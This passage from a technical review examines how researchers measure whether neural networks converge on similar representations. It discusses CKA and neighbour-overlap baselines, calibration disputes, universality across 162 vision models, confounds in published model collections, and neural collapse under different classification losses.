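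In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu's history score is one minus the average CKA over two layers, and it was 0.139 for these pairs despite their similar accuracy. The networks also disagreed on roughly 3% of the test digits. In a separate run of five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 updates on the common data, so longer training had not removed the difference. The difference also appeared when one network's early phase contained all ten digits upright and the other's contained all ten rotated by 90 degrees.

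The two networks seem to have encoded much the same information in different ways. New linear probes trained on 500 examples of each digit were equally accurate on both representations, to within half a percentage point. Mutlu also replaced the usual activation function, which outputs zero for every negative input, with one that lets a small negative signal through. This lowered the score in all five pairs tested, from 0.155 to 0.115 on average, but the difference was not significant in standard tests.

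Mutlu tested small networks on an easy task and claims only that the effect exists there. A more serious problem is that no control pairs learned the digits in the same order and differed only in the sequence of examples. Small early differences can grow during training, so such pairs might have ended up just as different. The score would then mostly reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than which digits came first. Mutlu also used no weight decay, the condition under which the linear autoencoders kept their initial differences.

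If a team fine-tunes one pretrained network on two objectives, the shared pretraining could make the objective look less important than it is. The team should train from scratch for each objective or treat training history as another factor.

### Untrained networks

To check how much similarity arises without learning, the team builds the same networks with random weights and computes the same scores on the same stimuli.

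In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the representations of 14 language models from eight families, both trained and untrained, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. They conclude that much of the convergence among language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes initially similar models diverge.

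The comparison shows that a CKA of 0.6 between two trained language models is not, on its own, evidence that they learned the same things. Chance can't explain the neighbour result, since unrelated networks would share only about 1% of their neighbours among 800 problems. More likely, random weights roughly preserve similarities already in the input. Two problems with many words in common will probably produce similar activity in any transformer (the architecture behind these models), trained or not.

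The trained models may still share something they learned. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one assumes that training leaves the architecture's contribution unchanged and only adds to it. Training may instead have replaced a strong similarity based on wording with a weaker one based on meaning. To find out, a researcher could remove whatever the inputs alone predict about each network's similarities and compare what is left. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* mentions a regression method of this kind by Cui and colleagues.

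The similarity also depends on which layers are compared. In the same study, CKA between trained models reached 0.944 in the middle layers but was only 0.274 in the layers after the point where a probe could first predict whether a model would answer correctly. The 0.612 figure seems to average over very different layers, and in the middle ones the trained models may well be more alike than the untrained ones. Comparing CKA layer by layer would settle this.

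Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.000 in the embedding layer, which first turns each token into numbers. They attribute this to the models' different vocabularies, but that is doubtful because even unrelated representations score slightly above zero on average (see the next part). Another possible cause is that every prompt ended in the same token. The activations came from the last token of each prompt, so the embedding would then have been identical for all 800 problems, leaving no variation to compare.

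### Shuffled stimuli as the chance level

Shuffling estimates the similarity score that two networks with nothing in common would get by chance. The researcher randomly reorders the rows of the second network's table but not the first's, so that one network's response to a spaniel, for example, is compared with the other's response to a fire engine.

For CKA this chance level can be high. Shi and colleagues give its average over all shuffles as

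√(P₁P₂) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of stimuli and P is a network's effective dimension, (Σλ)² / Σλ². The λs are again the amounts of variance along the network's main patterns, so P is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variance. With a thousand stimuli, two networks with an effective dimension of 10 have a chance level of 0.01, and two with an effective dimension of 500 have one of about 0.5. Nearest-neighbour overlap has a chance level of k/(n − 1) however wide the networks are. With k = 10 and 1,024 stimuli, that is just under 0.01.

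Gröger, Wen and Brbić show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that chance can distort comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models are usually wider, which can raise their CKA even if their representations are no more similar. They also have more layers, and many studies report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to score highly by luck. When the researchers replaced the activations with random numbers, the best CKA was higher for simulated 128-layer models than for two-layer ones.

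They correct for both effects as follows:

1. Compute the score s exactly as it will appear in the results, including any maximum over layers.
2. Shuffle the stimuli in one network, using the same new order at every layer, and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example 200 times.
3. Sort the shuffled scores together with the original, and take the score 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
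4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.10, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 captioned images and following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration cut this correlation to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which stimuli are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

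Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that the behaviour of random numbers explains why wider models score higher. They propose that a wider layer has room to keep the directions for different attributes nearly perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less and real similarity increases. Both accounts could be right. The shuffles use each network's actual activations, so the calibration does not assume that activations behave like random numbers.

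In October 2026, Shi and colleagues raised a stronger objection by showing that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. Each shuffle also takes a maximum over layers, so the threshold depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair where the two networks are most alike.

Suppose the best pair of layers in a small model has a CKA of 0.40 and no pair has a threshold above 0.10, so the calibrated score is 0.33. In a larger model, the best pair has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10, which would give a score of 0.44. But another pair has a threshold of 0.35, and the procedure applies the highest threshold of any pair to the maximum CKA, so the calibrated score is 0.23. Similarity then appears to fall with model size, although it rose in the best pair.

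Shi and colleagues checked this in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, reversed or shrank in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, but it remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. Calibration also barely affected the trend for a debiased version of CKA, whose average chance level is zero.

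The reply also has weaknesses. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum did not stop the trend from reversing in LLaMA-1, a result Shi and colleagues had not expected.

How the activations were prepared mattered even more. When Shi and colleagues clipped extreme values, as Huh and colleagues had done, the correlation between CKA and model size was 0.70 halfway through the BLOOMZ models. Without clipping, it was −1.00. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and model size fell from 0.84 with clipping to −0.92 without it, so the evidence for local convergence also depends on this choice.

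Gröger and colleagues seem right that raw CKA scores are not comparable across models of different sizes. Their stronger conclusion, that the overall arrangement of representations does not converge, no longer has good support, but neither does the opposite. A planned experiment can avoid much of the difficulty by fixing the layers and preprocessing beforehand, keeping widths equal where possible, and calibrating only at those layers.

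Two untrained networks will often beat the shuffled baseline, so it can't replace the untrained baseline. Its statistical guarantee also fails when stimuli come in groups, such as many frames from each of a few videos. In that case the researcher has to shuffle in a way that keeps the groups intact.

The effect of a change can be measured as a fraction of the range between the shuffled baseline and the ceiling. In a hypothetical case, if shuffling gives 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.85, the range is 0.55. A change of objective that lowers the score to 0.60 removes 0.25 of that range, or a little under half.

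### The choice of test stimuli

All these numbers depend on the stimuli. If the test set mixes dogs, trucks and buildings, two networks can score well just by separating the broad categories. A set of only dogs tests whether they agree about finer differences.

The number of stimuli also affects measured similarity. Shi and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 on nested sets of captioned photographs. The median for pairs of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but it hardly changed for copies of one language model trained from different seeds. The gap between the ceiling and the similarity across modalities therefore depends on the number of images. Keeping k at a fixed share of the set largely removes this dependence. At the same share, the medians for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other.

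Similarity scores tend to be higher for familiar stimuli. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) on common English words, and found more agreement on the more frequent ones. The pattern was consistent with an error that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, as ordinary sampling error does. This could mislead a team that varies the training data. If one dataset has thousands of pictures of bridges and another has a dozen, the networks may represent bridges differently because the second network's estimate is poor, even if both would reach the same representation with enough examples.

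Difficulty has a less predictable effect. Usama and Chang found a higher CKA on problems that most of their trained models got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). In mathematics the order reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they proposed this only after seeing the result.

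The stimuli should also not favour one training recipe. Held-out ImageNet pictures resemble the training data of a network trained on ImageNet more than that of one trained on Places365. It is sensible to use held-out pictures from each training set, plus another set that resembles none of them, and report the scores separately. If a change of objective lowers similarity on all the sets, the choice of pictures is unlikely to be the cause. If similarity falls only on pictures from one training set, the effect may have more to do with their resemblance to the training data than with the objective.

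## Comparing existing models that differ in one factor

Training 135 networks for one experiment takes a lot of computing, and research groups have already published thousands of trained ones. The design that takes the least computing is to collect published models and pick out sets that match on every factor but one. For example, several groups have trained the same vision architecture with the same objective on different collections of captioned web images. Comparing those models only requires running them on a common set of pictures.

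In *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), Muttenthaler and colleagues compared published models to find out what brings a network's similarity judgements closer to people's. Size and architecture made almost no difference, while the training data and the objective mattered much more. In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues made controlled comparisons among 224 models, measuring how well each one predicts activity in the human visual cortex. Convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well, as did models trained on images alone and models trained to match images with captions. The largest and most consistent differences came from the training images.

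Both studies compare networks with people, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether networks converge. Networks can predict brain activity equally well and still have clearly different representations, as Conwell and colleagues found for many models.

### A universality score for 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared the networks with one another. They took most of Conwell's collection, added six newer models, and showed all 162 the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For every photograph they recorded the activations in the layer just before the output. They then scored how widely each part of a model's representation recurs in the other models:

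1. For each model, compute a table of similarities between all pairs of pictures, Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where zᵢ is the model's representation of picture i. The similarity is 1 for identical representations and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by σ.
2. Find a table W with a row for each picture, 50 columns and no negative entries, such that WWᵀ comes as close as possible to S. Each column is a *dimension*, which gives every picture a loading of zero or more. One dimension might have high loadings for food and another for round metal objects. Two pictures count as similar to the extent that they load on the same dimensions.
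3. For each pair of models, match their dimensions one to one. The agreement between two dimensions w and v is their squared cosine, (wᵀv)² / (‖w‖²‖v‖²), and the matching maximises the total.
4. Correct for chance by shuffling the pictures 1,000 times, in the same way that Gröger and colleagues calibrated CKA.
5. Average each dimension's corrected agreement over the other 161 models. This is its *universality*. A model's universality is the average over its 50 dimensions.

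A food dimension would have a universality of about 0.30 if it scored 0.6 against 80 of the other models and zero against the remaining 81, or if it scored 0.30 against all of them.

The universality of the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost zero to 0.54. Even the highest value was well below the median agreement of 0.84 that Mahner and colleagues found when they repeated step 2 on a single model from different starting points. They did not retrain the models from new seeds, which would probably have given a lower ceiling than 0.84.

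Volunteers helped identify what 1,059 of the dimensions represent by looking for a property shared by the 64 pictures with the highest loadings on each. They found none for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the pictures shared a kind of object or a concept, sometimes along with a visual property such as colour. However, the universal dimensions did not make up more of a model's representation than the others. Removing one damaged the reconstruction of S about as much as removing a dimension peculiar to the model.

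The untrained networks had an average universality of 0.223 among themselves, compared with 0.196 for the trained models. Usama and Chang had similarly found that untrained language models resembled one another more than trained ones did. But when Mahner and colleagues scored the untrained networks against the trained ones, universality was only 0.047, close to the 0.030 that random noise produced, so the structure that untrained networks share differs from the structure that trained networks share. In a separate set of networks, Chen and Bonner (2025, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*) found that the dimensions untrained networks shared followed coarse gradients of brightness, while those that trained networks shared in their late layers grouped pictures into animals, food, sports and people. Training seems to replace one shared structure with another rather than add to it,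 which was also a possible reading of the language-model results.

### The contrasts

Mahner and colleagues next looked for matched sets of models within the collection, including Taskonomy and SLIP. Taskonomy is a group of ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or naming objects, using the same photographs of building interiors. The SLIP family consists of vision transformers trained on the same 15 million captioned images, each with one of three objectives. SimCLR trains a model to recognise two altered copies of the same picture, CLIP trains it to match pictures with their captions, and SLIP does both.

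In the table, ω² estimates the share of the variation in universality that the grouping explains, and g is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. The first five p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| What varies | Models | What stays roughly fixed | Result | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers, 3 hybrids | Classifying ImageNet-1K | ω² = 0.07 | .33 |
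| Task | 23 Taskonomy networks in four groups | Architecture, images | ω² = 0.60 | < .001 |
| Self-supervised method | 10 ResNet-50s, contrastive or not | Architecture, images | g = 1.76 | .065 |
| SimCLR, CLIP or SLIP | 9 vision transformers | Type of architecture, images | ω² = 0.38 | .43 |
| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 6 models on each | Architecture family | g = −0.18 | > .99 |
| Web dataset | 7 large CLIP models | Architecture, objective | Less spread than in random sets of seven | .009 |

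Among the Taskonomy networks, those trained to name objects or scenes were the most universal, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise were the least. Universality was almost unrelated to the number of weights or to accuracy on ImageNet. The result for accuracy is some evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that better models are more alike, although a single benchmark is a narrow measure of model quality.

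Mahner and colleagues conclude that "no single inductive bias accounts for universality", and suggest that universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. As evidence, they report that more universal models better predicted both the activity of neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (r = 0.74), which responds to objects, and which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76). The agreement with people could equally come from the training data, because people took the photographs and wrote many of the labels. The macaque result is harder to explain that way, but people also chose the objects in the test pictures, so it doesn't rule out a human influence.

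### What the non-significant results can show

The conclusion that no single factor accounts for universality rests mostly on differences that failed to reach significance, and some of these tests had little chance of finding one. The nine SLIP-family models show the problem most clearly. For comparisons of several groups,

ω² = d(F − 1) / (d(F − 1) + N),

where N is the number of models, d is the number of groups minus one, and F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Here F was 3.80, which gives 5.6 / 14.6, or 0.38. The published p-values imply a correction for five tests. With three groups of three models, F then has to exceed about 10.9 for significance, and ω² has to exceed 0.69. Even the Taskonomy effect of 0.60, the clearest in the study, would not have passed. Without the correction the p-value is about .086 and the threshold for ω² is still 0.48.

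An effect of 0.38 would be large if it were real, but nine models are too few to establish whether it is. The family contains a small, a medium and a large version for each objective, but the test treated differences due to size as noise. Comparing the objectives within each size might have been more sensitive.

The comparison between self-supervised methods has a similar problem. Contrastive models were more universal by 1.76 standard deviations, with a p-value of about .013 before correction. Correcting for multiple tests helps avoid claiming effects that don't exist, but it also turns more results into nulls, which makes it too easy to argue that a factor doesn't matter. It would be better to decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

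By that standard, the evidence that a factor is unimportant is strongest for architecture. The comparison used 64 models, and the 95% interval for ω² ran from −0.02 to 0.29. This excludes an effect as large as the Taskonomy estimate, but architecture could still explain over a quarter of the variation. For the two sizes of ImageNet, a rough calculation gives an interval for g from −1.3 to 1.0, which excludes very little.

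The seven CLIP models had more similar universality scores than random sets of seven models, which Mahner and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of web dataset matters little. But the models in those random sets differ in architecture and objective as well as data. The CLIP models' similar scores therefore suggest that something they share affects universality, which could be their architecture, objective, large size or training on captioned web images.

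A few smaller results also suggest that data and objectives matter. Mahner and colleagues scored four other models that shared an architecture and objective but were trained on different images. The model trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, about half that of the models trained on varied objects (0.102–0.106). Chen and Bonner analysed what appear to be the same four models and found a set of strongly shared dimensions. These findings are compatible, because a network trained on faces could share some dimensions with the others and lack many more. Further training to match human similarity judgements made eight out of nine models more universal. This comparison is unusually well controlled because it looks at the same model before and after the further training.

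The claim that "no single factor accounts for universality" is therefore true if it means that no factor explains all of it, but few people would have expected one to. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the objective and the data hardly matter.

### Equal universality does not mean similar representations

Even with a much larger collection of models, the universality score could miss an effect of the objective. Suppose 81 models learn one objective and 81 learn another, and that models share all their dimensions if they have the same objective and none otherwise. Each model then matches 80 of the 161 others perfectly, so every model has a universality of about 0.50. Comparing the scores of the two groups would show no effect of the objective, even though it determined the whole representation.

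Now suppose 120 models learn the first objective and only 42 learn the second. The scores become 0.74 and 0.25, and the objective appears to have a large effect, even though only the number of models with each kind of representation has changed. Mahner and colleagues say that universality is relative to the collection, and they found that the ranking of models was stable in random subsets (a correlation of 0.97). But random subsets keep roughly the same proportions of each kind of model, so the stable ranking doesn't rule out this effect.

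At least 64 of the 162 models learned to classify ImageNet pictures, so a Taskonomy network that learned to name objects shares a similar task with many models in the collection, while one that learned to remove noise shares its task with few. The object-naming network may have higher universality because it does what most of the other models do. This would fit the explanation that models converge because they share objectives at least as well as the explanation that they converge because of structure in the world.

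A more direct test would check whether models with the same objective agree more with each other than with models that have different objectives. Mahner and colleagues have published the dimensions of all 162 models, so this test would be fairly easy to run.

### Consistency across test datasets

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about objectives. They compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of pictures, including everyday objects, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. For each set, they computed linear CKA between every pair of models, giving 2,016 scores. They then correlated the scores from one set with those from another, and called this correlation consistency. It is high when the pairs of models that are most alike on one set are also the most alike on the other.

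The average correlation was 0.756, so a ranking of model pairs made on one set carries over fairly well to another. Consistency was highest for self-supervised models and lowest for pairs that combined a supervised classifier with a model trained on images and text. Size had a weaker influence, and it made little difference whether the models were convolutional networks or transformers.

Consistency and similarity can come apart completely. The table shows CKA for two imaginary groups of three models each.

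| Pair | Group 1, objects | Group 1, flowers | Group 2, objects | Group 2, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| A and C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The models in group 1 are not very alike, but their consistency is a perfect 1. Those in group 2 are nearly identical on both sets, but their consistency is −0.5. A universality score would rank group 2 higher. Ciernik and colleagues found a milder version of this in real models. The image-text models were the most similar to one another, while the self-supervised models were less similar but more consistent. Both studies can therefore be right about objectives, because the objective could strongly affect consistency without changing average universality.

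The consistency result may also arise partly because a correlation depends on how much similarity varies across pairs of models. Suppose each pair's CKA is the sum of a stable part and a part specific to the set of pictures. The expected correlation between two sets is then V / (V + E), where V is the variance of the stable part across pairs and E is the variance of the set-specific part. If the stable parts have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the set-specific parts one of 0.1, the correlation is 0.8. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation is only 0.5, although the scores are just as steady from one set to the next. Self-supervised models learn a wide range of tasks, so some pairs are probably much more alike than others, which would raise their consistency. Ciernik and colleagues mention this variety as a possible reason for their result.

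They also arranged the models on a map by similarity, which bears more directly on convergence. The image-text models and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters, and there was no obvious grouping by architecture or size. This suggests that objectives influence how similar representations are, as well as how consistent that similarity is. However, the clusters were judged by eye, and the objectives in the collection are heavily confounded with the training data.

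They also checked whether models that perform equally well are more alike, as we would expect under the Anna Karenina scenario. On image sets with a single kind of content, such as flowers, they usually were, and no successful models had dissimilar representations. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA. Perhaps there are several good ways to classify pictures with rich backgrounds and many unrelated categories, but few good ways to tell similar flowers apart. If so, studies that test convergence on only one set of pictures could easily reach different answers.

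### A more permissive measure

Chen and Bonner found strong convergence across architectures and tasks, but their measure makes a match easier to find than Mahner and colleagues' does. They split each layer into its principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much variance they carry. They then used regression to predict each component from all the sampled layers of another network at once, and tested the prediction on held-out pictures. They defined a component's universality as its median correlation with these predictions across the other networks. A feature could count as shared even if the second network spread it over many units or represented it at a different depth, whereas Mahner and colleagues required a single matching dimension in the layer before the output.

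The main sets of trained networks were:

- 20 ResNet-18s that differed only in seed;
- 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet;
- 9 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different tasks, including classification, contrastive learning and solving jigsaw puzzles.

In all three sets, most components had universality scores near zero, and a small group scored close to 1. Brain scans of eight people predicted these shared components best. Chen and Bonner infer that architecture and task have a relatively minor role in the features that networks share with the brain.

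The similar pattern across the three sets is good evidence that some features survive a change of architecture or task. We can't use it to measure how much such a change reduces similarity, because the sets also differ in other ways. For instance, the networks in the first set were smaller and were trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. To estimate the reduction directly, we would need a ceiling from networks that match those in the other two sets.

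The shared components also tended to be those with the most variance, so this result may partly reflect the bias that Lampinen and colleagues described. In the set with different tasks, the correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.68. It fell to 0.32 when Chen and Bonner controlled for each component's rank by variance, so high variance explains a good part of the relationship but not all of it. They also found that reducing each network to its 5 or 10 most universal components did not lower its similarity to the brain, as measured by representational similarity analysis. That method gives most weight to components with high variance, which makes the finding less impressive.

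The five studies largely agree on the influence of architecture. This is reassuring because they measured different things, but their results are not independent. Mahner and colleagues reused most of Conwell's models, and the same ImageNet classifiers and CLIP models often appear in collections of existing models.

### Factors that go together in published models

Research groups choose architectures, objectives and data to get good results, and tend to choose similar combinations. In the collection that Ciernik and colleagues used, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets. Every model trained on ImageNet-21K was a supervised classifier, and no image-text model was trained on either version of ImageNet. Comparing image-text models with classifiers therefore also largely means comparing huge web datasets with smaller, curated ones.

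Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They argue that the objective matters more than the data, partly because models trained on ImageNet-1K with various objectives did not show the low consistency of those trained on ImageNet-21K. This supports their claim but doesn't prove it. If nobody has trained an image-text model on ImageNet-21K, we can't use statistical adjustment to work out how it would have turned out. They also found that training on less diverse pictures noticeably affected consistency, so the data must matter too.

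The layer they used also varied with the type of model. For classifiers they usually took the layer before the output, for self-supervised models a layer that averages over positions in the image, and for image-text models the output of the image encoder. They suggest that the layer used for self-supervised models may be further from the training task than the layers used for the other models. Depth matters in Mahner's collection, where average universality fell from 0.377 in early layers to 0.196 just before the output, although each figure refers to a different set of dimensions.

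Models that share a label can also differ in how they were trained. AlexNet (2012) and ConvNeXt (2022) are both convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet-1K, but they differ in optimiser, length of training and data augmentation. These differences add noise to a comparison of architectures, and they can bias it if newer architectures usually come with newer training methods.

Finally, people rarely publish models that failed or that learned something unusual but useless. Mahner and colleagues note that their models are biased towards tasks that people find useful. Published models may therefore be more alike than the full range of networks that someone could train.

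### Shared teachers

Published models can also resemble one another because one was used to train the others. The clearest case is *distillation*, in which a smaller network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Meta's DINOv3 is a family of self-supervised vision models in which the smaller members are students of the largest. *The Platonic Universe*, which measures how similarly different models represent galaxies, found that the larger DINOv3 students were closer to their teacher than the smaller ones were, but no closer to other models.

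The usual version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that larger models become more similar to capable models in general. The DINOv3 result looks more like larger students imitating their teacher better because they have more capacity. A study that treated the DINOv3 models as independent and plotted their similarity to the largest one against size would seem to show convergence.

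Other kinds of teaching are easier to miss. The Taskonomy photographs had no human labels for objects and scenes, so Zamir and colleagues (2018) labelled them with networks trained on human-labelled collections such as ImageNet and Places. The Taskonomy networks trained to name objects were therefore partly imitating an ImageNet classifier. Mahner's collection contains many ImageNet classifiers, which is another reason why the object-naming networks might have scored as the most universal.

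The seven CLIP models have a similar problem. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP model to decide which pairs of images and captions to keep in its two datasets, and MetaCLIP tried to reproduce OpenAI's method of selecting data. Four of the seven datasets are thus linked to the one that OpenAI used, which makes the set a weak test of whether the data matter. The nine models trained further on human judgements also shared a teacher model, which had learned to imitate those judgements. They are probably better regarded as one demonstration that the method works than as nine.

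Mahner and colleagues recomputed universality after leaving out models from the same architecture family, and the ranking changed only moderately (a correlation of 0.83). This protects against some kinds of duplication, but it can miss a teacher and its student, which may have different architectures. To be safer, researchers could record which other models supplied each model's starting weights, labels or training targets, or filtered its data. They would then treat models with a common source as one family, leave out comparisons within families, and resample whole families when calculating the uncertainty. This would shrink most collections considerably and leave some combinations of objective and data with no models, so researchers would have to train new networks to fill those gaps.

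## Changing the training objective

A researcher can train new networks with a different objective and keep the images, architecture, optimiser and number of training steps the same. Only the output layer and the loss have to differ. Identical settings show what the objective does within one fixed procedure, but they may leave some networks half-trained. A learning rate that suits one loss may be too high for another, and one objective may need several times as many steps before it stops improving. The researcher can instead tune the settings for each objective and compare each at its best, but the settings then differ too. Saving copies of the networks throughout training makes both comparisons possible.

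Some changes to the training objective are much larger than others. Two networks may learn the same labels with different loss functions, or learn different tasks from the same images. Or one network may learn from labels while the other uses self-supervision, which means learning from the structure of the data alone.

### Another loss for the same labels

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied image classifiers that kept training after they had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. They found a pattern called *neural collapse*. In the last layer before the output, the activations for pictures of the same class moved towards their mean, and the class means spread out until they were about equally far apart.

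A short calculation gives the angle between the class means. Suppose there are K classes with equal numbers of pictures. After we subtract the overall mean, the class means add up to zero. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1).

The cosine is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for ImageNet's thousand classes. The average cosine can't be any lower, because the squared length of the sum of the unit vectors can't be negative. In idealised models, several losses lead to this arrangement, including squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers.

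Two fully collapsed networks would therefore have a CKA of 1 on their training pictures, even if they were trained with different losses. But this agreement would reflect the labels rather than real similarities between the objects. All the classes are equally far apart, so a spaniel is no closer to a terrier than to a fire engine. If someone shuffled the labels and both networks memorised them, the networks would agree just as well, even though each class would be an arbitrary mixture of objects such as spaniels and fire engines.

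Xu and Zheng (2024), in *Dependence Induced Representations*, explain part of this agreement. For an input x and a label y, they measure how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance:

i(x, y) = P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) − 1.

The logarithm of 1 + i(x, y) is the pointwise mutual information from Huh and colleagues' derivation, except that it now relates a picture to its label rather than to a nearby observation. Xu and Zheng split i into a sum of simpler parts,

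i(x, y) = Σⱼ σⱼ fⱼ\*(x) gⱼ\*(y).

Here f₁\* and g₁\* are the standardised functions of the picture and the label that correlate most strongly. Each later pair correlates as strongly as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Together, the functions f\* keep exactly the information in a picture that helps to predict its label. Two pictures have the same values of f\* if and only if they have the same probability of each label.

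The main theorem concerns a family of losses that Xu and Zheng call D-losses, which includes cross-entropy, the hinge loss used in support vector machines, and versions of both with common penalties. For any D-loss that has a minimum, some optimal representation has the form

f(x) = φ(f\*(x)),

where only φ depends on the loss. For many of these losses, the reason is convexity. Suppose two pictures have the same label probabilities but different representations. Replacing both representations with their average never increases the loss. If the loss also penalises large activations, the replacement strictly lowers it, so every optimal solution must represent the two pictures identically.

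In most training sets each picture has one label, so f\* depends only on the label and the optimum puts all the pictures of a class at one point. This explains the collapse within classes but not the even spread of the class means, because φ could place the classes differently for each loss. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation over every possible function, so the architecture plays no role. When applied to a training set, it doesn't cover new pictures.

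Real networks only approach this limit. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that the collapse is gradual and starts before the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 did not collapse on test pictures the way it did on training pictures. In several settings, networks that collapsed more on the training pictures performed worse on test pictures or new tasks.

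In ordinary training, the loss strongly affects how far the collapse goes. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine objectives and eight seeds for each. All nine used the same labels. Some changed the loss function, and others added a penalty or random noise near the output.

By CKA, most layers were very similar whichever objective the network was trained on. Consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th of the network's 16 blocks of layers. The table shows how five of the objectives affected the last layer before the output. Class separation is one minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall, so it would be 1 under full collapse. The next column gives the standard deviation of the cosines between class means, which would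 be 0 in that case. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the same layer to identify car models, a task the network was not trained on.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Variation in cosines | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 0.119 | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 0.096 | 54.8% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 0.080 | 56.1% |
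| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 0.045 | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 0.011 | 15.3% |

These networks were within a percentage point of one another on ImageNet, but 45 points apart on cars. Networks with greater class separation had discarded more of the differences between pictures within a class, or at least made them harder to extract. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on eight new tasks was −0.93. When Kornblith and colleagues instead retrained whole networks on the new tasks, the average accuracies all fell between 85.1% and 86.4%. This makes sense if the losses had mainly affected the last few layers, which retraining changes a lot anyway.

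The temperature in cosine softmax is a single number, but changing it can change the representation considerably. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.08 left accuracy on ImageNet almost unchanged, but increased class separation from 0.475 to 0.770 and halved the accuracy on cars, from 51.8% to 25.7%. Two networks trained with the same type of loss can therefore have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy but quite different last layers.

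The number of passes through the data varied between losses, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. This probably matters little, because the differences in class separation appeared early in training and the ranking of the losses hardly changed. The networks are small by today's standards, and the researchers restricted their conclusions to supervised classification with moderately sized models and datasets.

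The last layer of a classifier is therefore a poor place to test whether networks converge on the structure of the world. Two networks can look alike there because both have discarded almost everything except the label, or different because one has kept more information.

### Another task on the same images

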